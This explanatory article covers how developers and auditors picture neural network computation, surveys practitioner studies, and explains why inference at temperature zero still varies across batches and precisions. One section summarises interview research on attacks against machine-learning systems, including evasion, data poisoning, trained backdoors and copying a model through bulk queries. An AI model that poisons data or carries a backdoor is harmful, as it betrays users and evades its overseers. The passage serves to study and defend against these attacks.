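# How developers and auditors picture what a neural network computes, and how far those pictures can be trusted

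## What is a mental model, and what happens when a neural network runs?

A mental model is a person's simplified picture of how a system works, used to predict and explain what the system does. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs come close to what its developers want. The language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of weights, and no person can follow that much arithmetic. The developers who build these networks, and the auditors who check them for faults and dangers, therefore reason with mental models. They may picture a network as a fixed function from inputs to outputs, a stack of processing stages, a set of readable concepts, an algorithm, or a character with aims. These pictures sometimes lead to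 different predictions about the same network, so it matters how far each can be trusted.

### The idea in psychology and design

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than events unfold, so that a person can choose an action in time. *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) recounts his example, Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts with a crank. It matched the inputs and outputs of the real tides, yet nothing in its structure resembled the earth, the moon or the sea. *Modeling learner-controlled mental model learning processes by a second-order adaptive network model* quotes a stronger requirement from Craik, that a model "works in the same way as the process it parallels". A picture of a neural network can likewise match the network's outputs without working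 the way the network does.

Philip Johnson-Laird later developed an independent theory of how people understand descriptions and reason from them. In his theory, a mental model is iconic, meaning that its parts are related to each other in the same way as the parts of the situation, as far as possible. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* gives an example. Someone hears that A is left of B and that B is right of C, and imagines the row A, C, B. The row C, A, B fits the description equally well, so a person who imagined only the first row may report that A is left of C even though the description doesn't specify their order.

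Johnson-Laird and a colleague found a more striking error of this kind. People read that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. They then learned that Jane is kneeling by the fire, and had to judge whether she must be looking at the TV. Most said yes. But if the statement about Mark is true and the one about Jane is false, Jane could be kneeling by the fire without looking at the TV. Johnson-Laird and Ragni propose that people make this error because their intuitive mental models include what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. Nearly everyone makes inferences like this one with great confidence, so feeling that you understand something is weak evidence that your mental model is complete.

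In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman applied the idea to machines. He asked people to think aloud while they solved arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators. On the simplest calculator, users had to press CLEAR twice to empty every register, while the more advanced ones didn't need clearing before a new problem. People still pressed CLEAR several times on all of them, and some called their extra presses superstition. Norman thought the habit was sensible because one rule worked on every calculator and users didn't have to count presses.

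Norman concluded from these sessions, and from watching people use text editors, cameras and aircraft, that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people have little ability to "run" them. He also observed that people confuse similar devices and accept extra physical work to save thought. He held that a mental model does not have to be technically accurate, but must work well enough to guide action. His evidence comes from users of everyday devices, and some of it was informal, so it does not establish how specialists think about neural networks.

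Carroll and Olson (1987), in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, did not count a memorized procedure as a mental model, because it contains nothing about how the system works. For example, many users of one university computer system printed files by typing long, nearly meaningless strings of commands from memory. Someone with a mental model can mentally try out an action before taking it, work out what to do in a new situation, and explain why an action had the result it did.

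### Whose picture, and of what?

Carroll and Olson traced the confusion around the term "mental model" to writers who did not make clear who held the model or what it represented. With a neural network, four things need separate names. The working system is the network itself, with its weights and the computer that runs it. The designer's idea of the network is the plan of its layers and the training procedure. The mental model is the picture of the network held by whoever uses, debugs or audits it. A simplified account is a picture that someone has written down as a rule, diagram, algorithm or smaller program.

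Norman similarly distinguished the target system, the "conceptual model" that designers and teachers devise, the user's mental model, and the scientist's description of that mental model. Researchers can compare a written account directly with the network, but they have to study a person to learn how that person pictures it. The picture may differ from the account the person has just read.

Three years later, Norman (1986) added in *Cognitive Engineering* that users form their mental models from what he called the system image, made up of the controls, the display, the error messages and the manual. They never see the designer's idea itself. Good design makes the system image clear enough for users to arrive at roughly the designer's picture. Norman's successful examples included spreadsheets, which match the way accountants already think about budgets.

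That arrangement assumes a designer who knows how the product works, but the designers of a neural network know only part of how it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, states, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The developers chose the layers and the training method, but they did not write the procedures that the network acquired in training, and they have no blueprint of them. They are in much the same position with those procedures as Norman's calculator users were with their calculators, except that developers can read every number inside the network.

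### One forward pass, from text to text

Running a trained network on an input to get an output is called inference, and the weights stay fixed throughout. One run of the computation from input to output is a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Suppose one receives the text "The capital of France is".

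A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Each token has its own vector, a list of often thousands of numbers that the network learned in training. At this stage the vector for "France" is the same in every sentence. The network also needs information about word order, and designs differ in how they supply it.

The vectors then go through a series of layers. Each layer has two parts, and the first is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. At every position, the network multiplies the vector by three sets of weights to produce a query, a key and a value, which are also vectors. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier positions by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. It then converts the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1.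 The network mixes the values in those proportions, transforms the mixture with another set of weights, and adds the result to the vector at the query's position. For example, "France" might get a large share at the position of "is", which would make information about France available where the network predicts the next word. Several units in each layer, called attention heads, do this in parallel with different weights.

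The other part of the layer is the feed-forward network, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). It processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a set of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple rule to each number (in the original transformer, negative numbers become zero), and multiplies the list by more weights to return it to the original length. It too adds its result to the vector. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information, while feed-forward networks often transform it and retrieve facts.

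The running vector at each position, from which every layer reads and to which it adds, is the residual stream. For any layer,

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output.

Across all the layers, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything that every layer added, so researchers can split the final result into contributions from separate parts of the network. This sum is slightly simplified. Transformers also rescale the stream at certain points, but Barez and colleagues leave that step out of their equations because, for a fixed input, it roughly amounts to reweighting the contributions.

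After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more set of weights to get a score for every token in its list. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose the list held only three tokens, with a score of 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "London". The three powers are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A token that scores one point higher than another is always about 2.72 times as probable, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11. Attention uses the same formula to calculate its shares.

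A sampling program then picks a token. It may always take the most probable one or, more commonly in chat assistants, draw at random according to the probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. The program adds the token to the end of the text, and the network makes another forward pass for the next one, so an answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes. In practice, the computer stores some results from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them.

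### Why a complete record explains so little

These operations are all public knowledge, and anyone who has the weights can record every number in a forward pass. For a network that uses ten billion weights on each token, the record would contain about ten billion multiplications per token, or three trillion for a 300-token answer. The record would be complete and correct, but a reader still couldn't learn from it why the network gave that answer.

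The record is hard to understand partly because it is so long. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, point out that even decision trees and lists of rules, which people regard as transparent, become hard to understand once they are large enough. Similarly, scientists who build computer simulations of biological networks mentally simulated only limited aspects of their own networks when looking for errors, according to *Modeling complexity*, which draws on descriptions and self-reports from scientists in two laboratories.

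A shorter record would still have no labels. In ordinary software, a programmer gives a quantity a name such as "balance" or "temperature", so readers know what the number is for, but nobody named the numbers in a neural network. The numbers also don't each stand for one thing. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons (single numbers inside a layer) often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer.

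The record also doesn't show what mattered. Every layer added something to the stream, and most of it may have made no difference to this answer. Someone who asks why the network wrote "Lyon" wants the few facts that would have changed the outcome had they been different. In the example above, "Paris" was ahead and "Lyon" had a probability of 0.24, so if "Lyon" appeared, part of the explanation is the random draw. The rest is whatever gave "Lyon" a score of 1 and "Paris" only 2. Such an answer leaves out nearly all of the arithmetic, so abstraction is unavoidable, and whoever explains the output has to choose what to omit.

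Researchers use a few terms to describe what their mental models keep from the full computation. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that they think represents one property of the input or planned output. A *circuit* is a set of network parts and connections that they claim produces a given behaviour. *Attribution* scores how much an input or an internal part contributed to an output. An *intervention* changes an activation during a run to see what changes downstream.

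Barez and colleagues illustrate the need for interventions with an imaginary neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and barely active elsewhere. This correlation alone would not show that the network uses the neuron. If raising or lowering the neuron's activation also moves the output towards or away from blue things, the claim that it represents blue has much better support. Even with such support, a claim can be too broad. Researchers have found a pattern in the residual stream that makes a language model refuse more or fewer requests when they adjust it, but Barez and colleagues caution that the same network may also represent refusal in ways nobody has found.

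### Three standards for a simplified account

People who call a picture of a network "good" may be judging it by any of three standards. Faithfulness is how closely a simplified account matches the computation that produced the output. Researchers have formal tests for it, but these have their own difficulties. Predictive power, or simulatability, is how well a person or program can use the account to predict the network's outputs. Hong and colleagues use this standard when they describe interpretability as an alignment between a person's mental model of how a system will behave and its actual behaviour. Usefulness is whether the account helps someone do a particular job, such as finding a fault or deciding whether a system is safe to release.

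The complete record of a forward pass is as faithful as an account can be, and a computer can replay it to reproduce the output, but it is nearly useless to a person. Kelvin's tide predictor predicted well and sailors could use its results, but it is wrong as a description of what moves the sea. This is harmless while conditions stay the same. If dredging changes a harbour, the machine needs new settings, and no one could tell that from its gears. An auditor who knows only that a picture has predicted a network's past answers faces the same risk when the network meets a new kind of input.

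A faithful account can also predict badly if it covers too little. Researchers may correctly establish that one feed-forward network in a model retrieves facts about Paris. Barez and colleagues note that such a finding can capture a real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Someone who expected the model to lose those facts when that feed-forward network was removed could then be wrong.

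A mental model's accuracy does not determine how useful it is. The calculator users who pressed CLEAR several times understood the registers poorly, but their habit helped them avoid errors. Barez and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which researchers identify a mechanism and confirm it with interventions but still cannot reliably control the behaviour it produces. One cause is the "hydra effect", in which other parts of the network compensate when researchers disable one part. An intervention that steers the behaviour of one network may also fail in another.

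## What do developers and auditors believe about the networks they work with?

Researchers have studied practitioners' mental models mostly by interviewing them about what they believe and how they usually check a system. Less often, researchers watch practitioners work, which can also reveal the faults they miss. The most detailed observations are of data scientists working with systems simpler than neural networks, and there is much less evidence about professional auditors.

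### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether data scientists could use explanation tools to find common faults. They interviewed six data scientists about the problems they met in their daily work, built those problems into an exercise, and watched 11 people at a large technology company, all with some machine-learning experience, work through it.

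The exercise used records from the 1994 US census and a system that predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants worked with an additive model, which calculates its score as a sum:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(weekly hours) + …

A chart of each term shows exactly how that input affects the score. The other five worked with boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They also had SHAP, an attribution tool that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. Neither system was a neural network.

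Participants explored the data and charts, then answered ten questions, several of which pointed directly at a faulty column. The researchers counted a problem as found even if an answer mentioned only confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing.

| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled-in missing values | For 10% of high earners, the age column read 38, the average age | 4 |
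| Outdated data | A question about whether a system trained on 1994 data would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." appeared as different kinds of work | 1 |
| Redundant inputs | Two columns held the same information about education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours fell into four bands: 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
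| Too few examples to debug from | A request to improve the system using explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

The two problems that most participants noticed were outdated data and too few examples, which take general caution to spot more than close reading of a chart. The other four were in the data itself, and participants found them only 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet on average they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

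One participant saw that being 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate test on the data and took its agreement with SHAP about age as confirmation. But the test and the tool both used the altered ages, so their agreement couldn't have revealed the fault. Two participants instead relied very little on the tools, because the explanations weren't as clear as they had expected.

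Kaur and her colleagues observed that participants missed faults while being highly confident. They infer that people trusted the tools too much because the tools produced charts and were publicly available. Some remarks support this, such as one participant's comment that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". However, everyone in the exercise had a tool, so the results can't show whether people would have found more faults without one. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with 119 practitioners that included a group without tools. People with static charts gave answers that were 17% less accurate than that group's.

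### Do nonsensical explanations make people suspicious?

The 2020 study also included a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and systems. About half saw the tools' real charts. The others saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important and vice versa.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the underlying system was reasonable, so they didn't ignore the content altogether. But the survey found no significant difference in how reasonable they thought the explanations were, how often they voiced suspicions, or how ready they thought the system was for deployment. Across all the groups, about two-thirds leaned towards deploying it. One person who saw scrambled charts explained that a college education, a full-time job and a civilian spouse indicated a high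 income, which made "actual sense". Respondents may have been more willing to deploy the system than they would be in practice, since they didn't have to live with the consequences.

Most participants could not say what the charts measured. For the chart explaining a single prediction, only 5.6% accurately described the axis showing each input's score, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the system's predictions or the true answers. Some expected the tools to check automatically for social bias, which no such tool could do.

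More experienced people read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. They also had less confidence in the explanations and the system. These correlations were only −0.17 and −0.27, accounting for about 3% and 7% of the variation, though Kaur and colleagues call the relationships strong. The researchers had not planned these analyses. Individuals also varied a lot. Someone with two months of experience was worried by the spike in income around age 38, while someone with four years saw nothing wrong in scrambled charts.

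People who were more confident that they understood the charts also tended to answer factual questions about them correctly, with a correlation of 0.49. But they need to do more than read the charts correctly, because a chart can accurately show what a system learned from faulty data.

### Rules of thumb and the "right reasons"

People who train neural networks can't plot what the network computes term by term, as they could with a simple sum. Baweja, Jefferson and Fallon (2023), in *Developing Confidence in Machine Learning Results*, interviewed data scientists at a US national laboratory and analysed the interviews with the ten whose projects used neural networks. They asked the data scientists how they decided how confident to be in their results and how they noticed when something was wrong.

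All the participants found it hard to choose hyperparameters, the settings people fix before training, such as the number of layers. They worked by trial and error, guided by published results and rules of thumb from their own experience. One said there was no way to know whether the settings were correct, and that each data scientist had their own measure of success. Published results were an unreliable guide because authors often don't report the settings they tried and rejected. One participant wanted another person who knew neural networks to check whether the results looked right.

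Participants also described errors introduced during data preparation. In one case, someone took a long time to trace errors in a network's results back to that step. Another participant received data that someone else had processed, and only later discovered that the processing had caused errors. As in the census exercise, people who looked only at the trained system could miss a fault introduced earlier.

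The data scientists relied heavily on measures of accuracy to judge a finished network, but some also wanted to know why it produced a particular result. One was more confident when a network seemed to give its answers for the "right" reasons. In their discussion, Baweja and colleagues attribute this wish to data scientists in general, but one person's comment is not enough evidence for that.

It makes sense to want a network to be right for the right reasons, because one that relies on an accidental pattern in the training data may fail when that pattern disappears. But people judge whether a reason is right by comparing it with what they already expect, and some of the survey participants found sensible reasons in scrambled charts.

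### Whose expectations are right?

Hong and colleagues found that much of the interpretability work in companies consists of comparing people's expectations of a system. They interviewed 22 people from 20 companies, mostly data scientists and machine-learning engineers, about neural networks and simpler systems. The interviewees described three groups: builders, who design and train a system; "breakers", who use their knowledge of the subject, the product or the law to look for problems with it; and consumers, such as doctors and bank staff, who use its outputs. These people may have different mental models of the same system, and a builder often has to work out what the others expect.

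One head of machine learning turned other people's expectations into mathematical rules. A typical rule is that raising one input, with everything else unchanged, must never lower the score:

if x′ > x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

This let her promise users that a higher grade average or law school admission test score would never count against someone. The promise held whether or not the data supported it, because she had built the rule into the system. When such a rule greatly reduced accuracy, she wanted to know what was wrong with her expectation, and she complained that she had no good tools for finding out.

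Other interviewees had to decide whether to believe a person or the system. One consultant used the word "superstition" for clients' assumptions about their business that had never been true. A doctor who worked on a system for predicting deaths had hesitated to show explanations to medical staff. He feared that when the system relied on a symptom, they would mistake it for the cause of the illness and try to fix the symptom. He changed his mind after learning more about how the staff reasoned.

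Hong and colleagues infer from such accounts that a builder's own idea of the correct answer influenced whether they blamed the person or the system. One interviewee believed that human experts usually make small errors, while a system that doesn't understand the context can be wrong by orders of magnitude. That could be a useful rule for deciding which disagreements to investigate first, but the study did not test it.

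These interviewees were warier of explanation tools than many of the people in the census exercise. A data scientist in finance reported that LIME, another attribution tool, gave him very different results on each run. He found SHAP more consistent but still regarded its output as an estimate. Hong and colleagues had sought people who had dealt with interpretability problems or explained results to others, so their sample may have been more sceptical than most. They also relied on people's accounts of their own habits, whereas the census exercise observed people using a chart.

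### Attackers who don't need to break in

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 practitioners at small European companies to draw how their systems worked. The participants sketched the pipeline, from collecting data to using the trained system, and described where an attacker might interfere. The researchers then showed them examples of attacks. Nearly all the participants had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning, and about half had attended some on security. Their projects used several kinds of machine learning, not only neural networks.

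Many participants pictured an attacker as someone who breaks into a computer, but some attacks on machine learning need only the access an ordinary user has. In *evasion*, the attacker slightly changes an input to make the system give a wrong answer. In *poisoning*, the attacker tampers with the training data, which may include material that users upload. In *membership inference*, the attacker uses a system's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in its training data.

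When the interviewers brought up evasion, one participant said an attacker would need to know which keys the company used, which is a matter of access control. Another thought a poisoning attack would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although it could come through users' own uploads. A third took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a software library, while the researchers meant a pattern that a system learns in training and that later triggers an output the attacker chose. The questionnaire's wording partly caused that mistake, since the word has both meanings.

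They showed the same confusion about defences. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned some defence, and all 13 named conventional ones such as passwords or encryption. Only eight mentioned a measure that makes attacks on machine learning harder, and some of them didn't see it as a defence. For example, three had people review data or outputs for reasons other than defence.

Seven participants doubted that real attackers had the motive or ability to carry out these attacks, and four thought the problem was someone else's responsibility. The doubts may have been justified, since Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that harmful attacks of this kind may still have been rare. They also warn that their findings will become outdated as awareness grows. But one participant in cybersecurity had already seen criminals commit semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in AI systems. Another dismissed poisoning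 because his company had seen little of it so far, but that is weak reassurance because attackers try to keep poisoning from being noticed.

Self-reported training made no clear difference. One participant who claimed high knowledge of the subject seemed to think that poisoning applied only to neural networks. Another, who claimed none, correctly explained how someone could submit 100,000 images, collect the results and use them to build a copy of the system.

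The practitioners' drawings were in one respect more realistic than most academic work on these attacks, which usually studies a single trained system in isolation. Eleven participants presented their projects as a sequence of steps, and six described several pipelines or several uses of machine learning within one. This wider picture matters because it can be hard to locate a fault. A lead data scientist whom Hong and colleagues interviewed said that when something went wrong after a system had been connected to a company's data, he often couldn't tell whether the trained system or the software around it was at fault, or who should fix it. But a wide picture can also become vague, as when one of Bieringer's participants, asked to specify a threat, replied that it was "like everywhere".

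### Learning about a language model by trying it

Developers who build products on language models often work with a network that another company trained. They write instructions in ordinary language, called a prompt, and their software sends the prompt to the network along with new information each time. For example, a travel company's software might combine fixed instructions for a booking assistant with the current customer's details.

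Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, interviewed 20 developers who build software containing prompts for language models. Programmers ordinarily build a mental model of the code, but these developers had to build a mental model of how a language model would respond to their prompt. They learned by changing the prompt and seeing what happened, and drew on outside sources and earlier projects. Small details of wording mattered, and each language model had its own abilities and quirks. Even developers who had written dozens of prompts struggled to form a reliable mental model.

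This differs from the usual finding that experts have well-formed mental models of their field. One possible reason is that the developers were learning how a particular language model responds to a particular prompt, and some of that knowledge may be of little use when either changes. But the evidence comes from the developers' own accounts, and the researchers did not test how accurately they could predict outputs. The researchers also infer that unreliable mental models contribute to the rapid, unsystematic way developers revise prompts.

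In a follow-up study, *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers, watched 8 revise their prompts and surveyed 50. They listed 50 pieces of information that developers need when they change a prompt, then checked 72 research and commercial tools against the list. The tools did not meet 16 of these needs, including four of the most important. Even where a tool could help, most developers found the information by hand. The study reused some data from the earlier project, so the two are not fully independent. The researchers expect many of these needs to remain as language models improve, because people will still have to decide what they want from a product and judge whether they are getting it.

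Developers also differ in the role they give a language model at work. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) draws on interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology organisations, and distinguishes treating a language model as a tool from treating it as a teammate. It connects this choice to who takes responsibility for the results and how people oversee them. But someone can call a language model a teammate without believing that anything inside it resembles a colleague's mind, so the choice of role is weak evidence of how they picture its computation.

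### The thin evidence on auditors

No published study appears to directly measure what professional auditors believe about what happens inside the networks they audit. Hong and colleagues classed auditors as breakers and described their task as checking that a system meets legal requirements. That description comes mainly from the technical staff who worked with auditors.

In heavily regulated industries, builders and auditors sometimes wrote a document together early in a project, explaining what each input meant and why using it did not risk breaking the law. The finance data scientist who distrusted LIME said he had given internal auditors and legal staff charts and other tools until they trusted his work, and that this trust later gave him more freedom in choosing what kinds of system to use. Those auditors formed their picture partly from material the builder had prepared, much as Norman's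 users form theirs from the system image. If a builder misunderstands a system, an auditor who depends on such material could easily adopt the same mistake.

*Audit Cards* (2025) reports interviews with 10 experts in AI evaluation from companies, non-profits and government bodies. Some of them said that people judge evaluators mainly by reputation and by informal impressions of their work. Developers also decide for themselves whether to give outside auditors access to their systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), a discussion of the literature, adds that poor documentation makes audits harder, and that the European Union's AI Act treats explainability as essential without specifying how to achieve it for an audit.

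*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) comes closer to the auditors' own reasoning. It reports interviews with four practitioners who evaluated AI systems in e-commerce and were asked to think aloud as they worked. They tried to make a system misbehave, read records of earlier audits, and said which questions they would want an audit to answer. Four people from one industry are too few to establish what auditors in general believe, though their responses can suggest what evaluators look for in an audit record.

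*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a way to test directly whether people who contribute to AI research understand their own contributions. Auditors would ask each contributor open questions, repeat each answer back to check that they had understood it, and follow up wherever an answer suggested a gap. They would then grade the contributor's understanding against a written standard. The auditors could prepare with AI tools, but would have to run the meeting and justify their grades from their own understanding.

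Researchers could question auditors about a network in a similar way, by asking them to predict its outputs and comparing the predictions with the actual outputs. Grading an auditor's explanation of how the network produces those outputs would be harder, because researchers would need a faithful explanation to compare it with, and nobody has one for most of what a large network has learned.

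## Does the same input always give the same output?

Engineers commonly picture a trained network as a fixed function. Its weights no longer change, so the same text should always produce the same scores for the next token, and randomness should enter only when the sampling program draws a token. Jason Clinton of Anthropic relied on this picture in 2024, when users complained that the company's Claude 3 models had got worse since launch. The software developer Simon Willison reposted his reply: "The model file never changes and is immutable once loaded." Clinton added that every server ran the same software and that the temperature had not changed, so he saw no way for the models to drift.

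Everything he described can be true while the same request still gets different answers, even with the random draw switched off.

### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how much the random draw favours the highest-scoring tokens. The software divides every score *s* by the temperature *T* before it applies softmax:

probability of token *i* = e^(sᵢ/T) ÷ (sum of e^(sⱼ/T) over all tokens *j*).

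The earlier example, in which "Paris" had a probability of 0.67, assumed a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5 that probability rises to 0.87, and at 2 it falls to 0.51. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. If the network were a fixed function, greedy decoding would give the same text every time.

Developers who want some variety can instead fix the seed, the number from which the computer generates its pseudo-random draws. The same seed and probabilities give the same draws. But both methods work only if the network produces the same scores each time.

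### How other people's requests change the arithmetic

Computers store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the example of a computer that keeps three digits and so has to store the sum of 1230 and 23.4 as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, a total can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When the company added up the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders, it got 102 different totals.

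A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once, but in a typical forward pass the order of addition doesn't depend on which core finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the common explanation that a computer adds the same numbers in a different order because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disputed this. It repeated a large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time.

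The company instead attributed the variation to the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum between several cores and then add up the partial results, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The number of other users' requests can therefore affect an answer, although their text doesn't. The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests always gives the same results, but no single user controls the whole set.

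### How one near-tie separates two texts

Rounding differences are usually harmless because the top token is far enough ahead. Yuan and colleagues show a case where it wasn't. In one run, the network gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

The network used BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The probabilities in the first run imply a difference of about 0.125 between the two scores. BF16 values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for scores in that range, a single rounding could have created or removed the lead.

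Each chosen token is added to the input, so once two runs choose different tokens, their inputs differ, and even a fixed function would continue them differently.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight language model, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Most of the variety must have come from later points where the top tokens were almost equally likely. The test covered one prompt and one model, so the count of 80 isn't a general rate.

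The differences can also affect whether answers are correct. Yuan and colleagues ran four smaller language models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before answering, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points, and the spread was much smaller on larger tests. On a 500-problem test, more than 90% of that model's answers diverged at some point when it ran in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format. But FP32 takes twice the memory and time.

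### The price of repeatable inference

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the GPU routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller language model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

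Later work found that batch-invariant routines can also slow down other users' requests. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Using batch-invariant routines for that request cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) avoids rewriting every routine by having the server control the size and shape of each computation, and reports 15–324% more output than batch-invariant inference.

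Other conditions vary besides batch size. A server may process a long prompt in one go or in pieces, and may reuse stored results or calculate them again. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested all these variations in the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, by checking whether the complete lists of next-token scores matched bit for bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every type. When only the batch varied, for example, 193 to 256 of 296 pairs matched, compared with 70 and 81 in the ordinary modes.

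A mismatch in the last bit of a score often leaves the text unchanged, and Qin and colleagues don't treat every mismatch as a bug. But they show that someone who switches on a "deterministic" mode still needs to test it with their own language model and hardware. The researchers' system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven language models, though it ran more slowly than the ordinary modes.

### What providers promise

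Companies that sell access to language models generally don't guarantee repeatable text. OpenAI describes its seed setting as "best effort" and warns, "Determinism is not guaranteed." It also returns a code, the system fingerprint, which changes when the company alters the numerical configuration of its servers, perhaps a few times a year. Even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, the answer has a small chance of being different. Microsoft calls such variation "not uncommon". A user reported in a forum post, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that OpenAI had deprecated the seed in one interface and did not offer it in another.

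Anthropic tells developers that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs". Since Claude Opus 4.7, its Opus models have rejected requests that set any temperature other than the default, so developers can't request greedy decoding. Cohere promises that the same seed will produce the same tokens, but warns that model updates may invalidate the seed.

Software between the developer and the provider can also change a setting without warning. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) reports that this developer library used to drop an explicit temperature of zero, so requests ran at the default of about 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that its gateway ignores temperature settings for that model. In both cases, a developer could blame the network for randomness that came from ordinary sampling.

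### The network and the service built on it

A published network and a service with the same name can differ in much more than rounding, including in numerical precision. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same networks on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the network and the task. In one set of 100 maths problems, 59 pairs of answers diverged, and in 30 of those the top two tokens had exactly equal scores in BF16. Tools that make runs repeatable within one format did nothing to make the two formats agree.

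Providers can also compress the weights to 4 or 8 bits each, which is called quantization. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that providers have an incentive to do this without telling customers, because it cuts costs. A quantized network computes a different function from the original, though often a very similar one.

Many large language models also contain "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process each token. A component called a router scores the experts and picks the highest-scoring ones. When scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference could change which experts the router picks, and so which weights process the token. In some designs each expert accepts a limited number of tokens, so other requests in the batch can also affect the choice. But routing doesn't have to add randomness of its own. Qwen3-235B uses experts, and its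 1,000 completions were identical once the order of the arithmetic was fixed.

The service also changes what the network receives. Chat products usually put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and tools add material such as search results, which may change from day to day. In October 2026 OpenAI made background "compaction" the default in one of its interfaces for AI agents. Compaction shortens the record of a long conversation, so the network may be working from a shorter version than the one the developer has on file.

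Sometimes a different network produces the output. Anthropic runs Claude Opus 5 with separate classifiers that can block requests about cyberattacks, and developers can choose to have blocked requests automatically rerun on another language model. A service can also change while the name of the language model stays the same. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 announced that text from three existing language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark. Changes like these can happen even if, as Clinton says, the model file never changes.

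### Reproducing a fault

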